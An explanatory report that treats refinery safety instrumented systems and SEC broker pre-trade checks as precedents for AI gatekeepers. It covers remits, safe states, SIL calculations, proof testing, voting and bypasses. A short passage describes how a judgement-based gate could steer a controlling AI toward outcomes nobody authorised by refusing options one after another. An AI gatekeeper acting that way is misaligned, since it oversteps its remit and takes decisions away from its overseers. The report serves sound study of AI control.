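# Industrial safety interlocks and pre-trade risk checks as precedents for AI gatekeepers

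## What a safety gate is and what a bounded remit means

A safety gate is a device or procedure that an action must pass through and that can block the action before it takes effect. Two kinds have been in use long enough to leave a public record. Refineries, chemical plants and fuel depots use safety instrumented systems, also called interlocks or trip systems. These consist of sensors, a logic unit and valves, separate from the equipment that normally runs the plant, and they bring the process to a safe condition when a measurement crosses a limit. American stockbrokers run automated checks on orders before the orders reach an exchange, under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010.

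A petrol tank filled from a pipeline can have a switch near the top that trips when the liquid reaches a set height and closes a valve on the feed line. No operator has to notice anything or press a button.

Suppose a trader means to sell 1,000 shares but types 1,000,000. The broker's software compares the order's size with a limit the broker set beforehand and rejects the order before it reaches the exchange.

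Some AI safety researchers have proposed AI gatekeepers, systems that would check another AI's proposed actions against a safety requirement and then pass or block them. It is an open question whether such a gatekeeper's authority would stay within the limits its designers set. Industrial interlocks and pre-trade risk checks are relevant because people have run them for years under written rules, and what those rules permitted at the start can be compared with what they permit now.

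### Gates, controllers, monitors and penalties

Tank 912 at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, had a shut-off of this kind alongside several other arrangements that are easy to confuse with it. *Buncefield*, the account that the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's major-hazard regulators, published after the criminal trial, describes an automatic gauge that showed the fuel level on a control-room screen and could set off three alarms. An independent switch above the alarm levels was meant to close the valves on the incoming pipelines. The tank was filling with petrol overnight on 10–11 December 2005 when the gauge stuck at 03:05, and the switch also failed. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents, and more than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded. The blast injured over 40 people and killed nobody.

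A controller chooses actions. At Buncefield the control-room staff did this, though they had little control over the flow in two of the three pipelines that fed the site. In a more automated plant, a process control system does much of this work. A monitor watches and reports, as the gauge did until it stuck. A gate can block an action before it takes effect. A working switch would have stopped the fuel whatever the staff did. The sentences that a judge passed at St Albans Crown Court in July 2010 were an after-the-fact penalty. They may have changed how other companies behaved, but they came more than four years after the petrol overflowed.

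An alarm is not a gate, because it needs an operator to act on it, but British standards for fuel storage mostly treated an alarm with a diligent operator as good enough. The official inquiry, the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board (2007), argued in *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* that a gauge and a high-level alarm both depend on the same person, so anything that distracts or disables that person defeats both. It asked for a shut-off that needs no human action and shares no wiring or parts with the gauge.

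Engineers separate the gate from the controller for a similar reason. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated the overfilling of a vapour recovery unit, which captures the fuel vapour that escapes when tankers load. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* explains that the overfill protection depended on the ordinary control system. When that system failed, it held the inlet and outlet valves open and disabled the protection.

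Some industries cannot separate the safety system from the control system. Lundteigen (2026), in the engineering lecture notes *Safety Instrumented Systems*, points out that railway signalling and machinery have no separate control system because a fault in normal operation can be immediately dangerous. A green signal, for example, is part of running the railway and also permits a train to proceed. HSE guidance accordingly classes a control system as safety related if it must function to reach or keep a safe condition. "Gate" therefore names a function, whether or not separate equipment performs it. A person can also perform it. A floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it by hand may check it by hand too.

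The same distinctions hold in share trading, where the trader or trading program is the controller. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) describes checks that reject bad orders before entry, which are gates, and immediate reports of completed trades to a firm's surveillance staff, which are monitoring. It also mentions exchange rules on clearly erroneous trades, which apply after the trades have happened. The staff say gates are needed as well because errors in automated trading compound rapidly and can spread from one firm to others.

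### Safe states, missed hazards and false stops

Blocking an action helps only if the resulting situation is acceptable. Engineers call that situation the safe state, which Lundteigen defines as one where the risk of harm is "sufficiently reduced or eliminated". The safe state is a closed valve for the tank and an unsent order for the broker.

In other systems, the safe state can be harder to identify. An oil platform can usually shut down, but some chemical plants must run until a reaction finishes, a nuclear station must keep its cooling water moving, and an aircraft must keep flying until it reaches an airport. Exercise solutions from NTNU, the Norwegian university where Lundteigen teaches, contrast a shutdown valve, which can simply close when it loses power, with a fly-by-wire aircraft, whose automatic systems must keep working through a fault because pilots could hardly fly without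 them. Where no single state is always safe, Lundteigen advises picking the one that suits the most critical operating mode. Not sending an order can also cause harm, since a broker that blocks a client's attempt to close a losing position leaves the client still holding it.

A gate can also be wrong in two ways. It can fail to act when it should, as the switch on Tank 912 did (a missed hazard), or it can block or shut down something safe (a false stop). Lundteigen and Rausand make the same distinction in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, between a safety system that "does not perform on demand" and one that "performs without a demand". The second failure is also called a spurious trip, nuisance trip or false activation. Some false stops come from a broken part, and others from a misreading, as when a flame detector responds to sunlight or to a welder's torch, which is a real flame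 but not a danger.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, counts a false stop as a "safe failure" because the plant ends up in its safe state. Lundteigen and Rausand are more concerned about false stops, because restarting a plant is hazardous, shutdowns strain the equipment, and staff lose confidence in a system that keeps stopping for no reason. In a car, an airbag that fires on an open road can cause a crash.

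Measures that reduce missed hazards tend to increase false alarms, and vice versa. If either of two sensors can close the valve alone, one dead sensor no longer causes a missed hazard, but a false signal from either stops the plant. Brokers face the same trade-off. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, acknowledges in *Market Access Controls* that it can be challenging to catch erroneous orders "while not unduly inhibiting trading".

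### The five questions on remit

A gate's remit is what its rules allow and require it to do. It can be described by answering five questions, and the answers for the two opening examples are as follows.

| Question | What it asks | Tank shut-off | Order-size check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | May the gate only refuse, or may it also act? | Stops the flow | Rejects the order |
| Hazards | Which dangers does it look for? | Liquid above a set height | Orders of mistaken size |
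| Coverage | Whose actions must pass through it? | Every delivery into that tank | Every order the broker sends to a trading venue |
| Test | Does it apply a measured threshold or a judgement? | A measured height | A measured size, against a number the broker chose |
| Control | Who may change or suspend it? | The site operator and its contractors | The broker |

*Powers* are wider in industry than in the tank example. Lundteigen describes emergency shutdown systems that cut a facility's main power and start an emergency generator, and fire and gas systems that release extinguishing agents and start pumps. Starting a pump doesn't block anything, strictly speaking, but these functions are still close to gates because someone fixed the response in advance. A confirmed gas leak triggers the same steps each time. If the system were allowed to choose among responses, it would be a controller.

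A gate's list of *hazards* may be closed or open-ended. A tank switch guards against one hazard. The SEC's rule for brokers lists several, including orders above a credit or capital limit, orders at a wrong price or size, and duplicate orders. It also requires firms to meet all regulatory requirements that apply before they enter an order. Other rules set those requirements, so the list can grow without a change to the SEC's rule itself.

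*Coverage* needs a boundary, and disputes often arise there. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) places the duty on brokers with direct access to an exchange or to an alternative trading system (a trading venue that is not an exchange), including brokers that let customers use their access. SEC staff later clarified that the rule covers both orders typed by a person and orders generated by a program, but not futures contracts or brokers that reach the market solely through another broker.

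Setting a measured threshold can involve a hidden judgement, which complicates the test. When an order arrives, the software only compares two numbers, but SEC staff say that choosing the dollar limit takes "reasonable business judgment" and that a broker should be ready to show why it chose that limit. A full answer therefore covers both how the gate decides at the moment of action and how somebody chose the threshold.

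The brokers' rule is strict about *control*. The broker must keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control", and customers and affiliates may not adjust them. It may delegate certain regulatory checks by written contract to a customer that is itself a broker, but it remains responsible for them. The rule is meant to prevent the wrong party from suspending the checks. At Tank 912, the contractor's staff suspended the gate by accident. Its switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the staff thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and left it off.

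A remit is *bounded* when somebody has settled the answers to all five questions before the gate operates, and the gate's own operation cannot change them. A bounded remit can be large, and the people in control may still change it.

### Four kinds of change

The plainest way to extend a gate's remit is by written rule, where someone with authority rewrites one of the five answers and publishes the result. The Buncefield investigators proposed extending a gate's powers from warning to stopping when they asked depots to replace an alarm with an automatic valve. Anyone can read the proposal and the reasons for it.

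In drift by interpretation, the words stay the same but the people who apply them come to read them more broadly or more narrowly. This can happen through documents like the SEC staff's 2014 answers. They are not rules, and the Commission neither approved nor disapproved them, but a compliance officer would take a risk by ignoring them. Under one answer, each quote from a market maker, a firm that continuously quotes prices at which it will buy and sell, counts as an order. That may only restate what the Commission meant in 2010. Determining whether such an answer is drift requires comparing it with the original text.

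Multiplication means adding another gate without changing the remits of the existing ones. Industrial plants do this on purpose. An offshore platform may have separate systems for shutting down individual units, shutting down the whole facility, responding to fire and gas, and sometimes protecting against extreme pressure. Lundteigen's reason for keeping them separate is that a fault in a shared logic unit could disable them all. Each gate's remit stays narrow, but together the gates can stop a wider range of activity, and it may be nobody's job to review the total. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* faults brokers who rely on several stand-alone systems and never consider their controls in the aggregate.

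In erosion, by contrast, the gate covers less in practice while its written remit stays the same. FINRA gives the example of firms that leave limit-on-close orders, which execute at the day's closing price within a set limit, out of their price controls. It also wants firms to restore thresholds they have changed temporarily. If someone relaxes a limit for one busy afternoon and never resets it, the limit has eroded even though no policy has changed. Because a remit can erode in one respect while it extends in another, describing a gate as having "grown" or "shrunk" is of little use without specifying which part of its remit changed.

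### Three hard cases

For most of the trading day, US exchanges will halt all share trading for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. At 20 per cent they stop for the rest of the day. They halted trading this way four times in March 2020. A market-wide halt blocks every order, however harmless, but it is tightly bounded on the five questions. It may only refuse orders, it has one hazard and one published numerical test, and the exchanges can change it only through rules that need the SEC's approval.

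Unlike the order-size check, the halt ignores the individual order and responds to the condition of the market, much as the tank switch responds to the level of the liquid regardless of who is pumping. This makes false stops awkward to count. Nearly every order that a halt blocks would have been harmless by itself, but the halt guards against a danger to the whole market, so it is a false stop only if the market was in no danger.

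Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a flight-control function on the 737 MAX. When a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It played a part in the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people. The Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash (2019) and the US House transportation committee's report on the aircraft (2020) describe how Boeing expanded the function during development. Boeing first meant it for high-speed manoeuvres and limited it to moving the stabiliser 0.6 degrees per activation. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low-speed flight and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The early design had also required a high g-force, but Boeing dropped that condition,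 so one faulty angle sensor was enough to set the function off.

Deliberate design decisions changed the powers, hazards and test of MCAS, so this was extension, but the documents were not kept up to date. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found in 2019 that MCAS was never evaluated as a complete, integrated function in the certification papers. Control was also defective because, although pilots could cut off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser, Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

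MCAS, however, was not a gate. Pilots' actions did not have to pass through it, and it blocked nothing. Instead, it added movements of its own, sometimes against the pilots' efforts. It also had no harmless state to fall back on, since a false activation was itself dangerous. It is therefore a poor example of a gate whose remit grew out of control. It is better evidence about controllers that act on a threshold, and about how much risk a change in a system's powers can bring when the safety assessment is not updated to match.

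If a controller proposes ten options and a gate may refuse any nine of them, the gate in effect picks the tenth, even though its only formal power is refusal. This influence can be measured by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of options before refusal to options after it, the usual measure in information theory of how far a selection narrows the field. Refusing one option in ten gives log₂(10/9), about 0.15 bits. Refusing nine gives log₂(10/1), about 3.3 bits, more than twenty times as much influence from the same formal power.

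The power of a gate that may only refuse therefore depends on its test. If the test is a fixed threshold and only one of the ten options falls below it, the person who set the threshold did the narrowing, in advance and without knowing what the options would be. If the test is a judgement, the gate can choose which option passes, and by refusing one proposal after another it can steer the controller towards an outcome that nobody authorised it to choose.

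How much a gate can control by refusing actions depends on whether the system has a safe state. If a controller can stop and do nothing with little harm, a gate that rejects nine of its ten possible actions cannot force it to take the tenth. In an aircraft, or in a reactor that needs cooling, doing nothing may be the worst option, and a run of refusals comes close to a command. The order-size check constrains the trader much less. After a rejection, the trader can still cancel, send a smaller order or trade a different share, and the check has almost no influence on that choice.

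## How a safety instrumented system decides to stop a process

Engineers choose in advance what a pressure vessel's trip system measures, the reading at which it trips and the valve it closes, so the system has almost nothing left to decide during operation. The standards deal mostly with how engineers make those choices and show that the equipment will work.

### One function, from sensor to reset

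The standards call each protective task a safety function, which includes all the equipment that carries out the task. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes IEC 61508, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover (*Functional safety and IEC 61508*, 2004). When somebody lifts the cover by 5 mm, the safety function cuts power to the motor and applies the brake, so that the blade stops within a second. The function consists of the switch on the cover, the circuit, the motor and the brake, so it fails if the brake has worn out, even if the switch works.

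A safety instrumented system on a process plant connects a sensor to a logic solver, which controls a final element. For example, a vessel that incoming gas could overpressurise has a pressure transmitter that turns the pressure into an electrical signal. The logic solver, usually a programmable controller built for safety work, compares that signal with a fixed trip point. The final element is the valve on the inlet line, together with the devices that move it. In a common arrangement, the logic solver keeps a small solenoid valve energised, which holds air pressure against a spring in the main valve. When the reading passes the trip point, the logic solver cuts the current, the air escapes and the spring shuts the valve. A power cut also shuts the valve, so it causes an unnecessary stop instead of leaving the vessel unprotected without anyone noticing.

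A safety function also specifies how quickly the system must respond. *Overview of IEC 61508 & Functional Safety* (IEC, 2022) describes a vessel whose protective valve should open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. The function would fail if the valve took a minute to open.

Once the inlet valve closes, the pressure falls and the reading drops back below the trip point. If the valve then reopened by itself, the pressure would climb again with the original fault still there. The checklist for independent assessors reproduced in *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) therefore includes whether outputs stay in the safe state until a reset. Under IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, engineers must also write down how each function resets after a trip and whether a person must reset it.

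### Why engineers keep it apart from normal control

HSE's *Functional safety* describes ordinary plant control systems as normally designed for flexible operation and maximum production rather than accident prevention, and notes that their failure often leads to accidents. A trip system that shares parts with the control system could fail along with it, as the overfill protection on the vapour recovery unit did.

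Separation also affects the calculated chance of failure. Process plants rely on several layers of protection, which Lundteigen and Rausand's *Introduction* lists in order, from the design of the process through control, alarms and trip systems to relief valves, fire-fighting and the emergency services. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* makes independence part of the definition of a layer. If a relief valve and a trip system each fail once in 100 demands (occasions when the plant needs them), they will fail together once in 10,000 demands, but only if nothing can disable both at once.

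If the trip system and the controller read the same transmitter and it sticks at a low value, the controller lets more gas in while the trip system does nothing. The figure of 10,000 then no longer holds.

Analysts allow for this when they calculate risk. Under the method Lundteigen describes, they may credit the ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and only if that system did not cause the problem. IEC 61508 also gives designers a reason to keep safety functions separate, because if one system carries out several functions without enough independence between them, the whole system must meet the strictest requirement that applies to any of them.

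### From a hazard to a required probability

IEC 61508 sets out a life cycle of 16 phases, from the concept of the plant to the removal of the safety system. Engineers analyse the hazards, work out how much risk the safety functions must remove, write a specification, design and install the equipment, and then test, maintain and modify it for as long as the plant runs. Manufacturers of transmitters and controllers mostly use this general standard to develop and certify their products. IEC 61511 applies the same life cycle to process plants. Plant owners and engineering companies use it to assemble a system from parts that already have a certificate or a documented record of use.

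Neither standard lists functions that every plant must have. *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change*, a note from the control equipment maker Omron, states that IEC 61508 does not stipulate which functions an application needs or how reliable they must be. An analysis of the particular plant determines what each gate covers, and British regulators check that it does. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* requires operators of major-hazard sites to show a direct link between the safety system and the hazard it protects against, which makes it hard to justify a function with no identified hazard behind it.

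Plants often look for hazards in a workshop called a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. People who know how the plant is designed, operated and maintained go through it section by section, combining words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with flow, pressure, temperature and level. In Lundteigen's example, the group combines "more" with "pressure" and considers a separator vessel whose outlet valve might close by mistake. Gas would keep flowing in with no way out, and the vessel could explode. The group records the causes, consequences and existing protection.

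Someone must then decide how rare such an event must be. Lundteigen reports that the offshore oil industry often accepts the loss of a main safety feature, such as the support structure or the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years, and typically sets a limit ten times stricter for any single hazardous event. She adds that these limits are hard to set because any limit above zero means accepting some harm.

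Suppose overpressure arises in the vessel 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. The vessel's mechanical relief valve fails to open 1 time in 100. The company will tolerate an overpressure that no protection stops 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years.

The relief valve reduces the frequency to 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, which is still 100 times too high. A new safety function that closes the inlet must therefore have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of at most 0.01, or 1 failure in 100 demands. Engineers also express this as a risk reduction factor (1 divided by the PFD) of at least 100.

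IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands below apply to low-demand functions, which the plant needs no more than about once a year on average.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
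| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

For functions that act more often, like a blade guard that staff lift many times a day, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, give SIL 1 and SIL 2 as typical for process shutdown functions, and SIL 3 for last lines of defence such as isolating an oil well. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, though Lundteigen notes that many railway signalling functions meet it.

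The example is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Lundteigen picks the stricter level for a tank example on the same border, so this function becomes SIL 2. The relief valve has no SIL because it is purely mechanical, and the standards cover electrical, electronic and programmable equipment.

The figure of 0.01 is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. If overpressure arises twice as often as the group assumed, the function would need a PFD of 0.005. Companies take such frequencies from their own standard values, expert judgement and handbooks of failure data. IEC 61511 doesn't require any one method. Its guidance part, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), describes several in annexes that are for information only, and includes a worked example of an overpressurised vessel.

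The calculation can also lead a plant to add a gate. Layers of protection analysis (LOPA), a table-based method from the US Center for Chemical Process Safety, adds up the frequencies of an accident from each of its causes. In Lundteigen's LOPA example, the existing protection left a tank with an expected rate of one overpressure accident every 833 years, when the limit was one every 10,000 years. Adding a function with a PFD of 0.05, which opens valves to release the gas to a flare, reduced the expected rate to one every 16,667 years.

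### What the specification fixes

Engineers must then turn "SIL 2, closes the inlet" into a safety requirements specification that a designer can build from. IEC 61511 lists more than two dozen headings for this document, including the trip point, the safe state, the response time, the interval between tests, the reset procedure and the rules for bypasses. One heading covers individually safe states that are dangerous when they occur together, as when two vessels vent to the same flare at once and overload it.

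The specification must also state the highest rate of false stops the plant will accept for each function, so a designer can't meet the target for missed hazards by building a system that trips at every disturbance.

A higher SIL requires more design work as well as a lower probability of failure. Lundteigen's extracts from IEC 61508 list techniques that designers must or should apply, many of which become more demanding at SIL 3 and SIL 4. For software at those levels, for example, the standard highly recommends systematic checking of error-prone parts of the programming language. Designers who leave out a highly recommended technique must explain why. These requirements exist because nobody can calculate the probability of a programming mistake the way they calculate the wear of a valve.

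IEC 61511 also requires an independent review, called a functional safety assessment, before the plant starts and at regular intervals while it runs. Reviewers spot-check the hazard analysis, specification, calculations and staff training. Many companies hire an outside firm to do this.

### Proof tests and hidden faults

A shutdown valve may stand open for years, and if it has seized, normal operation will not reveal the fault. Operators will discover it only in a test or in an emergency. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure and look for it with proof tests. In a full proof test, they operate the whole safety function, from sensor to valve, and repair whatever does not work.

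HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance that a system has a hidden fault grows with time until the system is tested. IEC 61508 grades a safety function by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD), which NTNU lecture notes define as the mean of that rising probability over the interval between tests.

For a single channel, meaning one sensor, one logic solver and one valve with no spare, the average takes one line. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour and T the hours between tests. If the function worked at the last test, the chance that it has failed t hours later is close to λ × t. This rises in a straight line from 0 to λ × T, so its average is half the final value:

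PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

The overpressure function has a failure rate of 2 per million hours, and the plant tests it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0088. This is under the limit of 0.01, so the function passes.

If the plant tests every two years, the PFD doubles to 0.0175, and the function misses its target and falls into the SIL 1 band, even though its components are the same. Lundteigen points out that more frequent testing does not make equipment more reliable and only shortens the time a fault can stay hidden.

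Even the version that passes is above the limit for part of each year. The chance of a hidden fault reaches 0.01 after 5,000 hours, or about seven months, and climbs to 0.0175 just before the next test. The standard applies the limit to the average because overpressure might come at any time in the year. The average would understate the risk if overpressure usually came late in the interval between tests, for example if the test always took place in spring and overpressure was most common in winter.

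A failure rate of 2 per million hours is realistic for such a function, if slightly optimistic. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), from the 61508 Association, an industry body that promotes the standard, gives dangerous undetected failure rates per million hours of 0.5 for a pressure transmitter, 0.02 for the modules of a logic solver combined and 2.1 for a valve assembly. At the total of about 2.6, yearly tests would give a PFD of 0.0115, just over the limit, so the plant would have to test about every ten months. The valve assembly accounts for four fifths of the failures, and the logic solver, which makes the comparison, for less than a hundredth.

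The formula assumes that the test finds every fault, but HSE lists reasons why it often doesn't. Testing a canister of explosion suppressant would destroy it. Staff can't test some components in the usual way while the process is running, and they would be exposed to toxic or flammable material if they tested others. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) distinguishes partial tests, which leave some faults hidden, from full overhauls, which return the system to as-new condition.

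Suppose the yearly test on the vessel finds 90 per cent of dangerous faults, and the rest are found only at an overhaul every ten years. The faults that the test can find contribute 0.9 × 0.0088 = 0.0079. The remaining tenth stay hidden ten times as long, so they contribute another 0.0088. The total is about 0.017, so a function that met its target assuming a perfect test no longer does.

Plants are supposed to replace assumed failure rates with rates from their own experience. Staff record each fault, and a specialist classifies it and periodically recalculates the probability of failure on demand (PFD). If the PFD exceeds the required limit, the plant must test more often or improve the equipment. If it is comfortably below the limit, the plant may test less often and save money.

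### Voting between sensors

Designers can also add spare channels, and then need a rule for combining them, which engineers call voting. "One out of one" means there is a single sensor, which can trip the plant by itself. Under "one out of two", either of two sensors can trip it, and under "two out of three", at least two of the three must agree.

Voting changes the balance between missed hazards and false stops. The table uses the 61508 Association's transmitter, which has a rate λ of 0.5 dangerous undetected failures per million hours, with a test interval T of one year and the assumption that transmitters fail independently. A single transmitter has an average probability of λT/2 of failing to trip when needed. With one-out-of-two voting, the trip is blocked only if both transmitters have failed, so the average is (λT)²/3. With two-out-of-two voting, either failure blocks the trip, so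 the average is λT. With two-out-of-three voting, it is (λT)².

| Voting | Chance that the sensors miss a hazard | What causes a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 0.0022 | The only sensor misreads |
| One out of two | 0.000006 | Either sensor misreads |
| Two out of two | 0.0044 | Both misread together |
| Two out of three | 0.00002 | Any two misread together |

One-out-of-two voting gives the best protection against missed hazards but roughly doubles the rate of false stops. Two-out-of-two voting nearly eliminates false stops from sensor faults but doubles the missed hazards. Two-out-of-three voting does well on both, which is why designers accept the cost of a third instrument.

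These tiny probabilities assume that failures are independent. Identical transmitters on the same vessel may freeze on the same night or have the same calibration error. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) accounts for this with a common-cause factor, the chance that a failure in one channel also affects all the others. If the factor is 5 per cent, the chance that a one-out-of-two pair misses a hazard rises from 0.000006 to about 0.0001. The pair is then about 19 times less likely to miss a hazard than a single transmitter, compared with more than 300 times if failures were independent.

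Voting between sensors also doesn't make the valve more reliable. On the 61508 Association's figures, two-out-of-three voting between transmitters would lower the whole function's PFD from 0.0115 to about 0.0094, which just meets the target. A second valve on the same line would lower it to about 0.003 with only one transmitter, even with the same 5 per cent common-cause factor. But each valve assembly has 3.9 safe failures per million hours, which can shut the plant down when nothing is wrong, so the second valve would raise the function's overall rate of safe failures by half.

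Designers could still reach almost any PFD on paper by choosing optimistic failure rates. IEC 61508 limits this by requiring a minimum number of spare channels at each SIL, whatever the calculated PFD. That minimum also depends on how well engineers understand the device and on its safe failure fraction, the share of its failures that either lead to the safe state or are detected at once by self-diagnosis.

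In her SIL 2 overpressure example, the transmitter scores 85 per cent but contains software, so it needs a second transmitter. The valve scores only 62 per cent but is simple and predictable, so one is enough. False stops improve a device's score because they count as safe failures. The requirement to state a maximum rate of false stops counteracts this effect.

### Changes and bypasses

Once the plant is running, its owner can alter the safety function. IEC 61511 calls for management of change, a review that Lundteigen describes as a search for any reason not to make the alteration. The review covers trip points, voting, software updates, replacement instruments and test intervals. Engineers may have to revisit the hazard analysis even if they raise the trip point only slightly, because the original calculation assumed the old value. HSE's guidance for inspectors includes control of access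 to software functions in management of change.

A bypass is a more common and shorter-lived change. To test a transmitter without shutting down the plant, technicians first switch off the function that would respond to it. During the hours the bypass is in place, the function will fail on every demand. The specification must therefore define how people may apply and clear a bypass, and the operators must put other protection in place and monitor it.

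The single-channel formula leaves out the time lost to testing and repair. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, describe a Norwegian approach that includes it. This approach defines the total chance that the function is unavailable as the average PFD, plus the fraction of time lost to testing and repair, plus the chance of failures that no test would reveal.

If the overpressure function is tested yearly and bypassed for 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, its PFD is 0.0088 for 99 per cent of the year and 1 for the rest. The average is 0.99 × 0.0088 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.019. The function misses its target by a wider margin than it did with tests every two years.

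The plant can run in bypass for at most about 11 hours a year before the average exceeds 0.01. If an operator substitutes for the bypassed function by watching the pressure and closing the inlet by hand nine times out of ten, the bypassed hours contribute 0.001 instead of 0.01, and the total is 0.0097. That is just under the limit, but only if the operator has a separate gauge and no other duties.

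The table brings the cases together. The last column multiplies each PFD by the 0.001 overpressures a year that get past the relief valve.

| Arrangement | PFD | Unprotected overpressures per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.01 | 10 |
| Yearly tests | 0.0088 | 9 |
| Tests every two years | 0.0175 | 18 |
| Yearly tests that find 90% of faults, overhaul every ten years | 0.017 | 17 |
| Yearly tests, 1% of the time in bypass | 0.019 | 19 |
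| The same, with an operator who responds nine times in ten | 0.0097 | 10 |

A plant that has missed a test or left a bypass on for a week looks the same as before. When overpressure arises once a decade, many years may pass before anyone notices the lapse.

Some plants permanently rely on an operator as part of their protection. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classifies an alarm with a human response as a safety instrumented system when the combination must cut risk more than tenfold. This arrangement isn't a gate, but it falls under the same demanding standard.

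### What the probability leaves out

The PFD covers hardware that wears out or breaks at random, but not errors in the specification. If the specified trip point is too high, the valve will close at the wrong pressure in every proof test, and technicians will record a pass each time because they test against the specification.

HSE studied 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery and sorted them by the phase in which the main cause arose. IEC reproduces the results. Specification accounted for 44 per cent, changes after commissioning for 20 per cent, design and implementation for 15 per cent, operation and maintenance for 15 per cent, and installation and commissioning for 6 per cent. On these figures, nearly two thirds of the main causes arose before the systems entered service.

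The sample is small (44 per cent of 34 is only 15 incidents) and covers control systems in general. It also contains only failures, so it does not show how often a well-specified function goes wrong. But it is a good reason to distrust a PFD presented without a careful hazard analysis, and it supports the standards' emphasis on process as well as hardware.

Common causes of failure are another gap, and they matter more between layers than between sensors. The overpressure calculation multiplied the relief valve's 0.01 by the function's 0.0088, which assumes that they fail independently. If a single cause, such as solid deposits from the process, blocked both the relief valve and the connection to the transmitter once in 1,000 demands, overpressure would escape both layers about 0.0001 times a year, more than ten times the target. The function's own PFD would hardly change, so an engineer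 who looked only at that number would miss the problem.

The calculation also fails under deliberate attack, because it assumes that faults occur at random and independently of demands. An attacker can disable the safety function and then cause the overpressure. In 2017, attackers got as far as planting malicious software in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant.

According to IEC's 2004 guide, IEC 61508 does not cover precautions to keep unauthorised people from interfering with a safety system. The current edition dates from 2010, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date for its replacement. According to the scope in Genorma's catalogue entry for the new edition, *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the binding requirements on malicious action will apply only to the hazard and risk analysis. The scope refers engineers to separate security standards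 for the rest, so a safety function can have a correct SIL 2 calculation and still be open to tampering by anyone who can reach its software.

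## How a broker's pre-trade checks decide to stop an order

A hedge fund's trading program generates an order to buy 300 shares at $20 each. The fund cannot send the order to an American stock exchange in its own name, because exchanges admit only registered brokers as members. It uses a broker's membership, so the order carries the broker's market participant identifier, a code that identifies the member legally responsible for the trade. The Market Access Rule requires the broker to check the order before it reaches the exchange.

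### From the customer to the exchange

Under direct market access, the fund's order reaches the exchange through the broker's systems, which run the checks. The rule does not prescribe a sequence for them. The software might first confirm that the sender is an authorised user and that the fund may trade this share. It might then compare the price with the current quote, the size with a limit, and the order with others the fund has just sent. Last, it could add the order's $6,000 to the credit the fund has already used and compare the total with the fund's credit limit. If any check fails, the software rejects the order. Otherwise, it sends the order to the exchange.

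Under sponsored access, the order skips the broker's systems and goes straight to the exchange, though still under the broker's identifier. An outside technology firm may carry the order and may run checks on it. When nobody ran any checks, the industry called this "unfiltered" or "naked" access. The SEC acknowledged that customers had reasons to want these kinds of electronic access, which could cut delays, keep trading strategies confidential and lower fees.

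The broker, however, was responsible for orders it might not know about and could not stop. Some brokers simply accepted their customers' assurances that suitable controls were in place. The SEC cited a press report that Aite Group, a research firm, had estimated naked access at 38 per cent of average daily volume in the US stock market. Lime Brokerage, commenting on the proposed rule, said estimates ranged from 10 to 38 per cent.

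The SEC also listed trading errors. In September 2008 erroneous orders from a single market participant drove Google's shares down by as much as 93 per cent. A year later Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after one of the brokers it served went far over its credit limit. These cases show that weak checks were costly, but the SEC did not say that naked access had caused them. It cited the events of 6 May 2010, when market prices fell more than 5 per cent in minutes and then recovered, to illustrate how fast a shock could spread.

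The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, adopted it that November and gave brokers until 14 July 2011 to comply. Some commenters wanted the exchanges to run the checks instead, since every order arrives there and all members would face the same test. The SEC kept the duty on brokers because they bear the immediate financial risk of the orders, but exchanges may add their own checks.

### What the rule requires, paragraph by paragraph

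Paragraph (a) of the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines market access. After nine commenters raised the question, the SEC widened the definition to include the operator of an alternative trading system that admits customers who are not brokers, because no other broker would have checked those customers' orders.

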